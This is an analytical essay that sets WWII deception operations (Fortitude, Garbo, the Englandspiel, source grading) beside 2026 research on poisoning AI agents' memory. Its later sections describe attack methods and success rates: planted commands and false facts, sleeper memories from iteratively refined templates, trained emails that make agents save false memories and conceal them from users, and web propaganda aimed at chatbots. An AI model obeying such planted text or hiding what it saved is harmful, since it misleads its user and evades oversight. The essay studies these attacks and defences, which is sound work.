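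Later the planners used decrypts to fit new falsehoods to what was already in the file. In early 1944 decrypts showed that the Germans believed there was a full British army in Scotland with an American corps attached. Garbo's network then reported that the British Fourth Army, which did not exist, had its headquarters in Edinburgh, and Brutus added corps and divisions and described their badges in detail. Decrypts also showed that the Germans thought a shortage of landing craft and poorly trained American troops were delaying the invasion. Both points were true, so the planners emphasised them to make the invasion look further off. When the Germans doubted a report, Garbo could disown it before it harmed him.

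The Germans also supplied feedback directly, through the questionnaires they sent their spies. The British could learn from a question about landings in Denmark or southern Sweden what Berlin was worried about and what it did not know.

Decrypts were limited as evidence because they showed radio messages between German offices, but much less of what Hitler and his generals said in person.

### The First US Army Group

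Operation Fortitude, the deception plan for the Normandy landings, had a northern half that threatened Norway and a southern half that threatened the Pas-de-Calais, where the Channel is narrowest. The southern half needed an army to make the threat. The Germans already knew that the Americans had a ground headquarters in England, which actually handled training and administration. The planners presented it as the headquarters of a fighting force, the First US Army Group (FUSAG), waiting in Kent and Essex.

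The Allies gave FUSAG a real commander, General George Patton. The Germans rated him highly and had assumed his earlier lack of a command in England was a clumsy Allied trick, so his appointment matched their expectations. The Allies also assigned real troops to it on paper. American and Canadian divisions landed in western Britain, joined FUSAG, and then passed quietly to General Montgomery's invasion force, leaving administrative traces of their old assignment.

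From 24 April 1944 a small team of radio operators imitated the radio traffic of an army group of 150,000 men. At first they followed a script, and later they sent lightly edited messages from Montgomery's real units, which used only telephone lines and messengers. Dummy landing craft lay in south-eastern harbours. Real fighters flew thousands of sorties from airfields near Dover, where German radar could track them, and bombers hit the Pas-de-Calais about four times as heavily as Normandy.

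In late April the double agent Garbo reported that the US 6th Armored and 28th Divisions had moved to the Dover area, when they were near Swansea and in Wiltshire. A few days later Brutus, another double agent, reported the same. The Germans took this as confirmation, although the same British committee had approved both reports.

The planted picture appears in a summary that Foreign Armies West attached to its situation report of 5 June, the day before the landings. *Report No. 40*, the Canadian study, quotes the summary, which counted about 60 major formations in southern England, about ten in the centre and five or six in Scotland. It also reported that the Ninth Armoured Division was moving with other formations towards the harbours of the lower Thames. The division was real but minor. Garbo's network had built it up as a leading assault force during a sham invasion threat in 1943, then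 let it fade from January 1944 because it had no part in Fortitude. Five months later the Germans still listed it among the units preparing to sail. Other sources may have kept the division in view, since it existed, but its importance to the Germans owed a good deal to Garbo.

Before D-Day, much of FUSAG consisted of real divisions given a false location, so MI5's description of it as eleven non-existent divisions is too simple. Tavares also gives the number eleven, but for the imaginary divisions among the 34 that the Germans counted in southern England in late 1943. A false location was in some ways safer than a false unit, because a prisoner or a stray signal could confirm that the division existed. Alfred Jodl, the high command's chief of operations, took it for granted that the divisions were in the south-east. He told interrogators after the war that if the Germans had suspected anything,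 it was that the Allies had always meant to send those divisions to Normandy.

### How many divisions the Germans counted

Published figures for Britain disagree about both the German estimate and the truth.

| Date in 1944 | German figure | True figure | Ratio | Given by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 55 | 37 | 1.5 | Tavares |
| May | 79 | 52 | 1.5 | Tavares |
| 5 June | 75 or 76 "major formations" | – | – | *Report No. 40* |
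| June | up to 90 | 44 | 2.0 | Tavares |

Ben Macintyre's figures, 44 real divisions made to look like 89, nearly match the last row. The true figures of 52 and 44 probably count different things. Tavares describes the 44 as divisions available for the invasion, and some of the rest of the 52 may have been unfit for it. German estimates also differed. Ward's *D-Day bodyguard of deception was needed to protect the plan* (1994) reports that Hitler's staff expected 85 or 90 divisions, while Rommel's intelligence expected 35 to land.

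The estimate of 5 June deserves the most weight, because the office that kept the file wrote it at the time. It is close to the May figure of 79 and exceeds the real total of 52 divisions by a little under half. The common claim that the Germans believed the Allied army was twice its real size relies on comparing the highest German estimate with the lowest count of real divisions.

### The claim that von Roenne inflated the figures

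One story, summarised in Bowen's review of Anthony Cave Brown's *Bodyguard of Lies* (1975), blames the excess on Alexis von Roenne, who by then headed Foreign Armies West. In this account, von Roenne learned early in 1944 that the SD, the SS intelligence service, was halving his estimates before passing them upward, and his assistant persuaded him to double them in advance. The SD then stopped halving them, and the doubled figures reached Hitler's headquarters. Other writers say he inflated the figures because he hated Hitler, the same motive Macintyre suggested for his verdict on the Mincemeat letters. Von Roenne knew several of the officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944, and the Nazis hanged him that October, so no historian could ask him about his motive.

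The numbers in the table do not fit the story. If von Roenne had begun doubling his estimates in early 1944, the ratio of his estimate to the real total should have jumped between January and May. It stayed at about 1.5, as the estimate rose by 44% and the real total by 41%. If the May estimate of 79 was already doubled, his honest estimate would have been about 40, twelve fewer than the Allies had, and the Germans would have been undercounting despite years of planted units. The story fits only the June estimate of 89 or 90, and then only if the deception had added almost nothing to the count, although German files contained notional units.

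There are other reasons to doubt the story. Foreign Armies West belonged to the army staff, not to the Abwehr, and the SS did not complete its takeover of the Abwehr until 1 June. Bowen himself notes that the story may be considerably exaggerated, and cites the German writer Gert Buchheit, who held that the important estimates came from the armed forces high command, not from von Roenne's office. Cave Brown relied heavily on interviews given long after the war. Macintyre writes that von Roenne accepted every bogus unit regardless of the evidence, but the Germans rejected five of the 26 in Plan Wantage.

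He may still have inflated some of his estimates. As in 1943, a high estimate helped to keep troops in the west, and a low one could get him into serious trouble if the Allies landed in strength. But planted reports explain the excess well enough without assuming sabotage.

The story is still useful because it describes how a file can be corrupted even when the source and accuracy of every incoming report have been checked. An analyst can change the total afterwards, perhaps with good intentions. If he expects his superior to halve a figure, he can double it so that the right number reaches the commander. This works only while both of them keep distorting the figure. Once the superior stops, the commander receives twice the honest estimate and has no way of knowing.

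Planted reports and inflated totals can also combine, since an officer who wants a higher total can list the fictitious divisions an enemy has planted. A planted report has a source and a date, so a later investigator can find it and check what else came from the same spy, but an altered total can be detected only if the office has kept the original count.

### Garbo's message and the panzer divisions

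To protect Garbo's standing, the Allied commanders let him warn the Germans of the invasion a few hours before it began. He told Madrid to listen for an urgent message at three in the morning on 6 June. According to MI5, the German operator did not come on the air. According to Tavares, Madrid received the message but did not pass it on until 6.08, after the bombardment had started. On either account the Germans were at fault, and Garbo sent them an indignant complaint.

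Garbo sent his most important message two nights later. Tavares dates it to just before midnight on 8 June and MI5 to 9 June, and both can be right. Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)* quotes the writer Nigel West as saying that the transmission lasted 122 minutes. Garbo said he had consulted his sub-agents and reported that strong forces remained in the south-east and that Patton's army group had not moved. He concluded that Normandy was a diversion to draw off German reserves before an attack elsewhere, probably in the Pas-de-Calais. Brutus had reported on the same day that FUSAG would operate separately from Montgomery's force.

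The length of the transmission should itself have made the Germans suspicious. Terry Crowdy, another historian whom Coldspur quotes, points out that British operators in occupied Europe had orders to stay under five minutes to avoid detection. Apparently nobody in Madrid or Berlin asked how a spy in wartime England could transmit for two hours without being caught.

Garbo also claimed that the Allies had 75 divisions in England before D-Day, which implied that most of them had yet to land. An officer who checked this against the Foreign Armies West estimate of 5 June would have found almost the same total. The match was weak evidence for Garbo's claim, because the British had spent years helping to produce that estimate.

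The message reached Hitler through Jodl by 10 p.m. on 9 June. By 7:30 the next morning, Hitler had cancelled orders sending reinforcements to Normandy, and the 1st SS Panzer Division halted. Bletchley Park decrypted the German version of the report that Garbo's handler had sent to the high command. The BBC's *The piece of paper that fooled Hitler*, which published the document, presents the decryption as the moment when the Allies knew that the ruse had worked. The document shows at least that the Germans took the report seriously enough to pass it to the top.

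Garbo was not solely responsible for halting the division. Karl Heinz Kraemer, a German officer in Stockholm whom MI5 did not control, had reached the same conclusion through Swedish military contacts, and another German source there expected landings in Norway and Denmark. Hitler had all of these reports. The timing makes Garbo's message a likely cause of the order, but it doesn't show what Hitler would have done without the message.

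### How long the Germans waited

Allied planners wanted fourteen days to build up a secure beachhead, but the false threat to the Pas-de-Calais continued through July, nearly eight weeks after the landings. During that time, Garbo explained to the Germans why Patton had turned up in Normandy. According to MI5, the Germans kept two armoured and nineteen infantry divisions in the Pas-de-Calais throughout July and August.

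Fortitude cannot be credited with all 21 of those divisions. Rommel already had about eighteen divisions north of the Seine before D-Day, because that coast offered the shortest crossing and the most direct route to Germany. Tavares counts only seven divisions that could have gone to Normandy and did not, and notes that four armoured and motorised divisions went there anyway.

Hitler remained concerned about Normandy despite Fortitude. In the spring he insisted on reinforcing it, over the objections of his commander in the west, Gerd von Rundstedt, and on 6 May Jodl told Rundstedt's headquarters that the Cotentin peninsula in Normandy would be the enemy's first target. The deception did persuade the Germans that a second and larger landing would follow the first. Rommel later proposed bringing divisions from the Pas-de-Calais to Normandy, and Rundstedt overruled him.

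The inflated count may have mattered less to the German belief in a second landing than most accounts suggest. The Allies landed about eight divisions on D-Day. That left about 70 in Britain by the German count of 79, or 44 by the true count of 52. Either was plenty for a second invasion, but the Allies lacked landing craft. The Germans had known about the shortage before D-Day, so it might have made them doubt a second landing. The location of Patton's army group and the dummy craft in nearby harbours were therefore at least as important as the number of divisions in the group.

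Historians have several other explanations for the slow German response. Allied bombing had cut bridges over the Seine and wrecked railways, so a division might move slowly even when it had permission to go. Many coastal divisions had little transport. Hitler controlled part of the armoured reserve himself, and Rundstedt and Rommel disagreed about how to use the rest. Bad weather had put the defenders off guard, and Rommel was at home in Germany on the morning of the landings. Bowen accepts that without the deception Allied losses would have been much greater and success probably slower, but thinks it may be an exaggeration to call the deception decisive.

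The evidence that the deception worked is weaker for Norway. The northern half of Fortitude threatened an invasion by the invented Fourth Army, and the Germans kept twelve divisions in Norway until the end of the war. However, the German army there had sent its radio reconnaissance units to Finland to listen to the Russians, so some of the people meant to hear the Fourth Army's signals were not listening for them. The double agents' reports got through, but Hitler had always feared a landing in Norway and might well have kept the troops there anyway.

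## How false records enter an AI agent's memory and change what it does

When Garbo reported a division, a German clerk had to decide whether to add it to the order of battle. In most AI agents, a language model makes the equivalent decision about what to add to memory, guided by a few lines of instructions from the developer. In 2026, several research groups measured how often an outsider can get a false entry into memory this way, and how often that entry then changes what the agent does.

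### Nine weaknesses in how AI agents save information

Dash and colleagues listed nine weaknesses that let an outsider exploit the four occasions when an AI agent writes to its memory.

Two of the weaknesses that let false records into an agent's memory are in the model. It can mistake a sentence on a web page for a command to save something, and when a session mixes text from several sources, it can't reliably tell which source a claim came from.

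Two more weaknesses are in the developer's written instructions. OpenClaw, an open-source personal AI agent, has a vague rule about saving relevant or important information, so it may save a well-chosen lie that seems to be both. The instructions for compressing a long session usually don't require the model to separate the user's words from a stranger's.

The other five are in the surrounding software:

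- Nothing checks an entry between the model's decision to save it and the moment it enters the store.
- The user's messages, tool outputs and old memories share one context window, so any of them can affect what the model saves.
- An outsider can make a text long enough to trigger compression while the text is still in the window.
- Some AI agents turn finished tasks into reusable procedures without any inspection.
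- Some then refine those procedures, treating every run without an error as proof that the steps are right. A false step becomes harder to remove the more often the AI agent uses it, much as the Abwehr's trust in Garbo grew with each report.

### Success rates on OpenClaw and Hermes

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a set of 3,240 test cases, to measure the danger. Each case gives an AI agent an ordinary task, such as handling email or reading a file, with text planted in the material. After the session, a separate language model acts as judge and checks whether the planted content is in the agent's memory. The agent then gets a related question in a new session, and the judge checks whether the false entry affects the response.

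The tests used two open-source AI agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-120B. The average attack success rate was 50.46%, counting every false entry that reached memory, whether or not it had any effect. An average of 41.05% of those entries influenced the later session.

These averages combine results from two very different AI agents. In the table, "both" is the first rate multiplied by the second, which gives the share of all attempts that succeeded from start to finish.

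| Planted text | OpenClaw: written | Used, if written | Both | Hermes: written | Used, if written | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember something | 18% | 44% | 8% | 43% | 86% | 37% |
| Command that waits for the user's "yes" | 68% | 14% | 9% | 76% | 93% | 70% |
| Claim repeated until a summary includes it | 45% | 11% | 5% | 85% | 70% | 59% |
| Plain false fact | 8% | 6% | 0.5% | 65% | 42% | 27% |
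| Made-up account of a past success | 32% | 12% | 4% | 73% | 35% | 26% |
| False step in a reusable procedure | – | – | – | 58% | 62% | 36% |
| Average | 34% | 17% | 5% | 67% | 65% | 43% |

Since the model was the same, the gap between 5% and 43% comes from the software around it. Hermes saves information more freely and compresses its memory sooner. It also copies its stored memory into the start of every new session, while OpenClaw retrieves stored memory only when the model searches for it. Dash and colleagues conclude that the settings that help an AI agent with long tasks also make it easier to poison.

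The results come from one model, and others may behave differently. In the email, Slack and web cases, the researchers also gave the AI agent the planted text labeled as untrusted outside data. A real attacker's text would not carry that warning, so the true rates in those cases could be higher.

### The attack with 360 plain false statements

The plain false fact almost always failed on OpenClaw, mainly because the model rarely saved it. A memory system that saves every exchange doesn't have this protection. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested one such system, Aegis, which Karunanidhi's own company develops.

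The test used LongMemEval, a standard benchmark that places the evidence for each question among about 50 earlier chat sessions. Aegis retrieved the 15 entries that best matched the question. Claude Sonnet 5 then answered from those entries alone, or said they did not contain the answer.

For 120 of the questions, Karunanidhi had a small language model write a plausible false answer and three short chat exchanges asserting it, given the question and its true answer. In one case, the user had 20 Spotify playlists, but the planted exchanges gave the number as 15. The text contained no instructions, and Karunanidhi did not revise it to make it work better. The 360 false exchanges made up about 1.2% of the memory store.

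With false entries in the agent's memory, accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300. A false entry came first in the search results for every question, and false entries made up a fifth of what the model read before answering. They ranked so high because the small model that wrote them had reused the wording of the question, which raised their cosine similarity 0.32 above that of the genuine evidence. The genuine evidence matched less closely because a user who mentioned the number of playlists in passing had no reason to phrase it like a future question.

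The 1.2% figure makes the attack sound smaller than it was. Karunanidhi planted three entries against every question in the test, and the true answer to many questions probably appeared in only one or two places. To plant entries this way, an attacker has to know what the user will ask, which is easy to find out if the AI agent has a narrow job, such as paying suppliers, and much harder if it is a general assistant. But an attacker who tested and revised the planted text could do better than Karunanidhi did.

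### Why screening refused none of them

Aegis screens each entry before storing it. It checks the format, looks for passwords and personal data, and compares the text with known patterns of hostile instructions. A language model also classifies entries from untrusted channels. The screen rejected none of the 360 false statements, though in a separate test it caught 83% of instructions hidden in outside content and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained suspicious words.

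"You have 15 playlists" and "You have 20 playlists" differ only in the number. A screen that checks only the text cannot tell which is false, and one that already had access to the number of playlists would not need the memory. The Germans could not spot the lie in Nye's letter for the same reason. The screen did well on hidden instructions because those have features it can detect. In 62% of them, strings that looked like login details triggered its check for leaked passwords.

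Dash and colleagues got a less extreme result when they tested four existing detectors of prompt injection. The best of them, PromptArmor, flagged 84% of the planted texts that contained explicit commands or triggers and 42.5% of those that did not. The second figure may be well above zero because some of the false facts, unlike a wrong number of playlists, imply that the reader should do something odd. One says it is standard procedure to re-enter network passwords at an unfamiliar web address.

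Karunanidhi also criticises attack success rate because it doesn't show how much usefulness a memory has lost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant used to answer 85 of 100 questions correctly. After an attack, it still answers 30 of those 85 correctly, but it gives the attacker's answer to 30 and says it doesn't know the other 25. The attack success rate is 30%, but the user has lost 55 correct answers. A defence can also reach an attack success rate of zero by retrieving nothing. Karunanidhi therefore reports the share of the original accuracy that survives, which in this example is 30 / 85, or 35%. This measure revealed a fault in Aegis's own ranking by provenance, which at one setting shut out true entries along with false ones.

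### False memories that lie dormant

A false memory planted in an assistant can lie unused for weeks until somebody raises its subject. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) calls this sleeper memory poisoning. In the attack it studies, the attacker controls only a document that the user asks the assistant to read, such as a web page or a shared file. The attacker tries to make the assistant save a false memory about the user, for example that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain outside address.

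The researchers found a suitable text by trial and error. One language model proposed a template, the researchers tried it on a batch of documents, and a second model explained the failures so that the first could revise the template. The finished template works with many documents and false memories. The researchers could also reword a false memory so that it scored higher against the questions a user was likely to ask later.

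They tested the template on 700 pairs of documents and false memories, with six models that were current in spring 2026. When the assistant managed its own memory, it saved false memories about the user's preferences or beliefs in 64% of attempts with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in 89 to 99.8% with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. False memories meant to change the assistant's actions were harder to plant. Claude saved 6.5% of those, and the other models saved between 67% and 97%. The memory set-up also affects the result, since GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when the researchers ran it with the set-up of another company's assistant.

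To see what happened later, the researchers put false memories in a store alongside ordinary ones, removed the document and opened a new session. Half of the new requests concerned the subject of the false memory. The memory system retrieved the false memory for 90 to 98% of those requests, but for only 3 to 18% of the rest.

The paper's abstract highlights that 60 to 89% of retrieved memories led to the action the attacker wanted. That range covers only related requests where the false memory was already in the model's context. Measured from the original document to the final action, the attack succeeded in 3 to 66% of related requests, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated ones. For false memories meant to change the assistant's conversation instead of its actions, the range on related requests was 41 to 74%.

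Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on each of three assistants through their public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases and Kimi in 22. The researchers had picked attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so these results show that the method works on real products but not how often it would work with a new document.

### False memories planted by email

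An attacker can get false records into an agent's memory more easily by email, because anyone who knows the user's address can send one. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, describe an email that gives a false new address for a colleague. The AI agent saves the address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker. Across five AI agents and four models, about 98% of their disguised emails got into memory and about 60% changed later behaviour. AI agents with long-term memory tend to keep every interaction, which makes the first figure less surprising.

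Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, set a harder test for their attack, MemGhost. The attacker sends a single email, and the attack succeeds only if the AI agent saves the false memory, doesn't reveal it in any reply to the user, and acts on it in a later session. The researchers built a local imitation of a personal AI agent and trained a language model to write emails that worked well against it. They then sent the emails for 56 new cases to the real software, among ordinary messages in a test inbox.

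With OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, the attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the AI agent checked the inbox on a schedule while the user was away, and in 75% when the user had asked for the check. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 71% and 48%. Simple commands to save the same memory without mentioning it failed every time on both models, so the attack's success depended on the wording that the trained model had learned.

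The attack depends heavily on the user not asking what the AI agent did. When the researchers added a request that the agent report what it had checked and done, success on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 fell to 1.8%, or one case in 56. The agent still saved the false memory in 68% of cases, but its report nearly always revealed the attempt. With the same request, another model, MiniMax-M2.5, saved the false memory in 98% of cases but revealed the attack in most of them, because it tends to include its private reasoning in its replies. As developers train models to give shorter and tidier reports, users may have fewer chances to notice such attacks.

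These were laboratory tests with invented users. The emails started in the inbox without passing through a spam filter, and the researchers did not study how memories merge or fade over weeks of use. MemGhost is good evidence that a single email can be enough, but it doesn't show that criminals are using the method.

### Companies that plant recommendations

The field evidence from early 2026 concerns advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that were meant to plant something in an assistant's memory. The companies were real businesses, not criminal groups, and worked in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. One sold security products.

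Most of the links sat behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened an assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. Because this text arrives where the user normally types, little distinguishes it from a request the user wrote. Free tools generate such buttons, and their makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

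Microsoft counted the companies that tried this, but its findings don't show how often it worked. The results varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in its own assistant, Copilot. Microsoft's story of a finance chief who signs a costly contract because of a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical. The count covers only links that passed through email, so it may miss many buttons on ordinary web pages.

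A successful recommendation may do little harm by itself. But many of these websites carry comments and forum posts from strangers, and an assistant that has stored a site as trustworthy may trust those as well.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a current wartime case of text planted on the open web. Its websites spread Kremlin claims, many about the war in Ukraine. The network started in April 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion, and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The Decoder notes that one of the sites has fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, which is one reason researchers suspect that its operators are writing more for chatbots than for people.

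A chatbot can pick up such an article from a web search while answering a question, or from its training data if a developer included the article there. Neither route requires agent memory, so the network works mainly through web search and perhaps training. However, an AI agent that read one of the articles could also save a claim from it to memory.

Audits of the effect have produced very different results. NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories from the Pravda network and reported in March 2025 that they repeated its claims a third of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit from the following month, put 13 questions to four chatbots repeatedly and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. The paper criticises NewsGuard for not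 publishing all its questions and for choosing obscure ones designed to get past the chatbots' safety filters.

In October 2026 the disinformation research group GDI found a much larger effect when it tested chatbots on subjects that mainstream news hardly covers, known as data voids. In its report *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. Two months later, Greene and Shapiro reported in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less often than earlier work had suggested. Their audit was larger and automated. The chatbots repeated propaganda less often when asked general questions about Ukraine than when asked about specific Kremlin stories. When they did give the Kremlin's version,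 they questioned it more than half the time.

The choice of questions explains much of the disagreement. A chatbot that searches for a well-covered event finds plenty of reliable reports, but if only the Pravda network has written about an alleged laboratory in Armenia, the search will return little else. In the 416-answer audit, all 34 citations of Pravda sites came from narrow questions like this, although only three of the 13 questions were broad. A propagandist can exploit such gaps in coverage, known as data voids, by looking for a subject that nobody else covers and publishing about it. Data voids are therefore compatible with deliberate manipulation, although the audit treats the two as alternative explanations.

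The sources an AI assistant cites can also vary with the language of its answer. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones, though citing a source does not mean endorsing it. The rate did not rise as the election approached, which suggests that the differences come mostly from how the assistants choose sources rather than from a campaign aimed at the vote.

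### What the attacker can see

After Garbo sent a report, the British could read the Abwehr's radio version of it and learn whether Berlin believed it. The attacker in the MemGhost tests gets no feedback after sending the email, and doesn't know which model the AI agent uses, what its memory already contains or when it will read the message. If the user notices the false entry and deletes it, the attacker never finds out and so, unlike Garbo, can't make an excuse.

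Rehearsal makes up for some of this. Zhang and colleagues found that an email's score against their imitation AI agent correlated at 0.84 with its success against the real ones. But rehearsal only shows what tends to work on a type of AI agent, whereas the British learned from decrypts what a particular German office believed that week.

Some attackers can tell whether their deception worked. One who plants a false account number knows it worked if the money arrives. The operators of the Pravda network can check most easily, because they can ask public chatbots questions and see whether the answers repeat their stories.

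## Checking where a record came from

A false record can read exactly like a true one, so detecting it often requires checking where it came from. The British had a way to check radio messages from their agents in the occupied Netherlands. An operator who was transmitting as a prisoner could tell London so by leaving out an agreed sign. Captured operators began leaving it out in March 1942, but for more than a year London kept sending people and weapons, and the Germans captured them.

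### The security checks and the Englandspiel

The Special Operations Executive (SOE) was a British service that supported sabotage and resistance in occupied Europe. In November 1941 its Dutch section parachuted a saboteur, Thijs Taconis, and a wireless operator, Huub Lauwers, into the Netherlands. The Germans arrested Lauwers on 6 March 1942. Hermann Giskes of the Abwehr and Joseph Schreieder of the SS security service then had him keep transmitting to London as if he were free. The operation became known as the Englandspiel, or "England game".

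The Germans already knew a good deal about British ciphers. TracesOfWar's *England game* dates the start of the affair to August 1941, when the Germans arrested Hans Zomer, an operator for the intelligence service MI6, who had kept old messages in both coded and decoded form. A message in the right cipher therefore proved little about who controlled the radio.

As a separate safeguard, SOE gave each operator a "bluff" check and a "true" check, which were agreed signs to include in his messages. If the Germans interrogated him, he could reveal the bluff check but never the true one, so the true check's absence would warn London. This account comes from an explanation that the British Foreign Office drew up in 1949 for a Dutch parliamentary inquiry, reproduced in *Het Englandspiel en de geheime diensten in Londen* (Becker and Becker, 2024). Lauwers told the inquiry that his instructions allowed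 him to work with the Germans to avoid torture, provided he left out his check. He left it out and expected London to notice.

London instead told him to prepare for another agent, who landed on 27 March and was captured immediately. Later arrivals brought more radios, which the Germans used to arrange further landings. By April 1943 they controlled 18 radio channels to London. *Spy fiasco cost Britain 50 agents* (Lashmar and Staerck, 1998) reports from files released that year that London even radioed one operator, "You ought to use your security checks," which told the Germans that a check was missing if they did not already know.

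According to the same files, SOE sent 56 agents to the Netherlands up to October 1943, and the Germans were waiting for 43 of them. Only eight of the 56 survived. The Germans executed 36 at the Mauthausen concentration camp in September 1944. They also shot down 11 aircraft during the operation. Becker and Becker count 51 SOE agents in German hands, presumably including those who, like Lauwers, were caught some time after landing.

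### Why London carried on

The Foreign Office gave three reasons why SOE had not drawn the right conclusion in 1942. Atmospheric interference garbled many messages, so staff often could not tell whether a check was missing. Many operators forgot their instructions. SOE's experience in other countries also suggested that a missing check did not prove capture.

These reasons would excuse ignoring a missing check in one message, but they are much weaker for a long series. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a free operator forgets the check in 30% of his messages and a captured one always omits it. One missing check multiplies the odds of capture by 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3. Six in a row multiply them by about 1,400 if the free operator forgets at random. If instead one free operator in ten misunderstood the instruction and always omits the check, six omissions multiply the odds by only about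 10. But several Dutch operators omitted their checks, and London would have needed the same innocent explanation for each of them.

When messages were too garbled for staff in London to tell whether a check was there, the staff had no evidence that the operator was free. They still treated these messages as if they had passed.

Somebody in SOE also raised serious doubts about the Dutch network as early as July 1942, but the head of the section ignored them. Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, later wrote that he became suspicious because the Dutch messages contained no coding mistakes, although frightened operators working in hiding normally made many. He reported this in January 1943. His account comes from a 1998 memoir, but SOE's own post-mortem also found a "failure when suspicion had once been aroused to test suspicions".

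London doubted the true reports that arrived from outside the radio network. On 23 June 1943 MI6 received a telegram that the Germans had arrested eight SOE parachutists. SOE mainly investigated whether the telegram's source was reliable. In August two captured agents, Pieter Dourlein and Ben Ubbink, escaped and got word to London through Switzerland. Giskes used one of the radios the Germans controlled to warn London that the two men had changed sides. The warning helped to discredit the men, who could expose the German control of the radios, and when they reached England in February 1944 the British put them in Brixton prison.

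Historians and officials have explained London's behaviour in very different ways. In 1949 the Foreign Office official Ivo Mallet listed treason, a deliberate plan to wipe out the agents, a sacrifice of the agents to improve Schreieder's standing as a supposed British double agent, and stupidity or carelessness. He found the last least unlikely. A Dutch inquiry reported in 1950 that there had been serious mistakes but no treason. However, the British had some control over the evidence it heard, since they chose and briefed the witnesses and told them they could withhold information. The internal letters are better evidence, because they show that officials who feared a scandal looked for signs of a plot and found none. But those officials had incomplete records, because a fire and several clear-outs had destroyed much of SOE's archive.

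In 2003, the Dutch jurist Jo Wolters revived the idea of a plot. He argued that MI6 and the Twenty Committee had misled the Germans about Allied strategy by knowingly letting them capture agents. Becker and Becker reject this because it rests on no established fact and ignores contrary evidence.

The economist Hugh van der Mandele suggests "tunnel vision", a reluctance to consider alternatives to a favoured line of thought. He notes that other SOE sections also missed signs that the enemy was running their radios. SOE's rivals in Whitehall twice came close to having it abolished, so it was under great pressure to show results and had reason to prefer good news. Incompetence in an organisation that badly needed a success explains the known facts without a conspiracy.

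The true check gave the right signal, but London didn't act on it. In one respect this was worse than having no check, because Lauwers transmitted believing that it would protect others. MI6, by contrast, broke off contact when its captured operator Van der Reyden left out his check, according to TracesOfWar. The Germans still arrested nearly all of MI6's agents in the Netherlands by other means, but they couldn't use that radio to catch more.

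If free operators really did often forget their checks, breaking off contact every time one was missing would have cut SOE off from many of them. Short of that, SOE could have asked an operator something that only he would know and that he could answer falsely under duress, or dropped the next agents at a place it had not mentioned over the radio. A check that produces many false alarms can still be useful if the first response to an alarm is easy and does little harm when the alarm is false.

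### Grading the source and the content

Intelligence services also needed a way to record smaller doubts about where a report came from. The usual system dates back to the British Admiralty's wartime Naval Intelligence Division. It rates the source of each report with a letter and the content with a number.

| Source | Meaning | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
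| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

NATO staffs still use this scale with nearly the same wording. Its designers graded the source and the information separately because a good source can pass on a rumour and a known liar can be right. A grade of A4 means that a trusted source has sent something doubtful, which a single score would not show.

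Analysts find it hard to judge a source's reliability separately from a report's credibility. In 1968 Baker, McKendry and Mace examined the grades that American staffs gave reports in an army exercise, and found that most paired a letter for the source with the corresponding number for the report, as in B2. The psychologist Michael Samet tested army officers in 1975. They relied more on the number than on the letter when judging whether a report was true, many did not treat the two as independent, and they disagreed widely about how likely a report with a given grade was to be true.

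David Mandel and colleagues published two experiments in 2023, each with about 25 professional analysts. The analysts saw combinations of the grades and estimated the probability that the information was accurate. When the letter and the number conflicted, analysts agreed less with each other and were less consistent when they judged the same combination again. The scale therefore worked worst in the cases its designers had separated the two grades to handle. The analysts saw only the grades and not the reports, so the experiments don't show how analysts would combine the grades with everything else they know.

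Even a careful analyst has to decide who counts as the source. General Nye would have earned an A as the source of the main Mincemeat letter, but it reached Berlin through Spanish officials and an Abwehr station that wanted it to be real. A grade also summarises past performance. Lauwers may have deserved a B on 5 March 1942, but his earlier messages could not have shown that the Germans would arrest him the next day.

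### How much weight to give trust

Some memory systems for AI agents have a rough equivalent of the letter grade. Aegis, the system Karunanidhi tested, gives each entry a trust level based on the channel it arrived through. A caller can declare a lower level than its own but not a higher one. When Aegis searches the memory, it converts the levels to numbers ranging from 0 for untrusted content to 1 for the system itself, with internal content, such as the user's own messages, at 0.7.

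Aegis ranks entries by a weighted sum:

score = *w*ₛ × similarity + *w*ₜ × trust + other terms

Suppose that a true internal entry and a false untrusted one compete for the same question. The false one has been worded to match the question, so its similarity is higher by an amount Δ. If the other terms are equal, the true entry ranks higher only when its advantage in trust is greater than its disadvantage in similarity:

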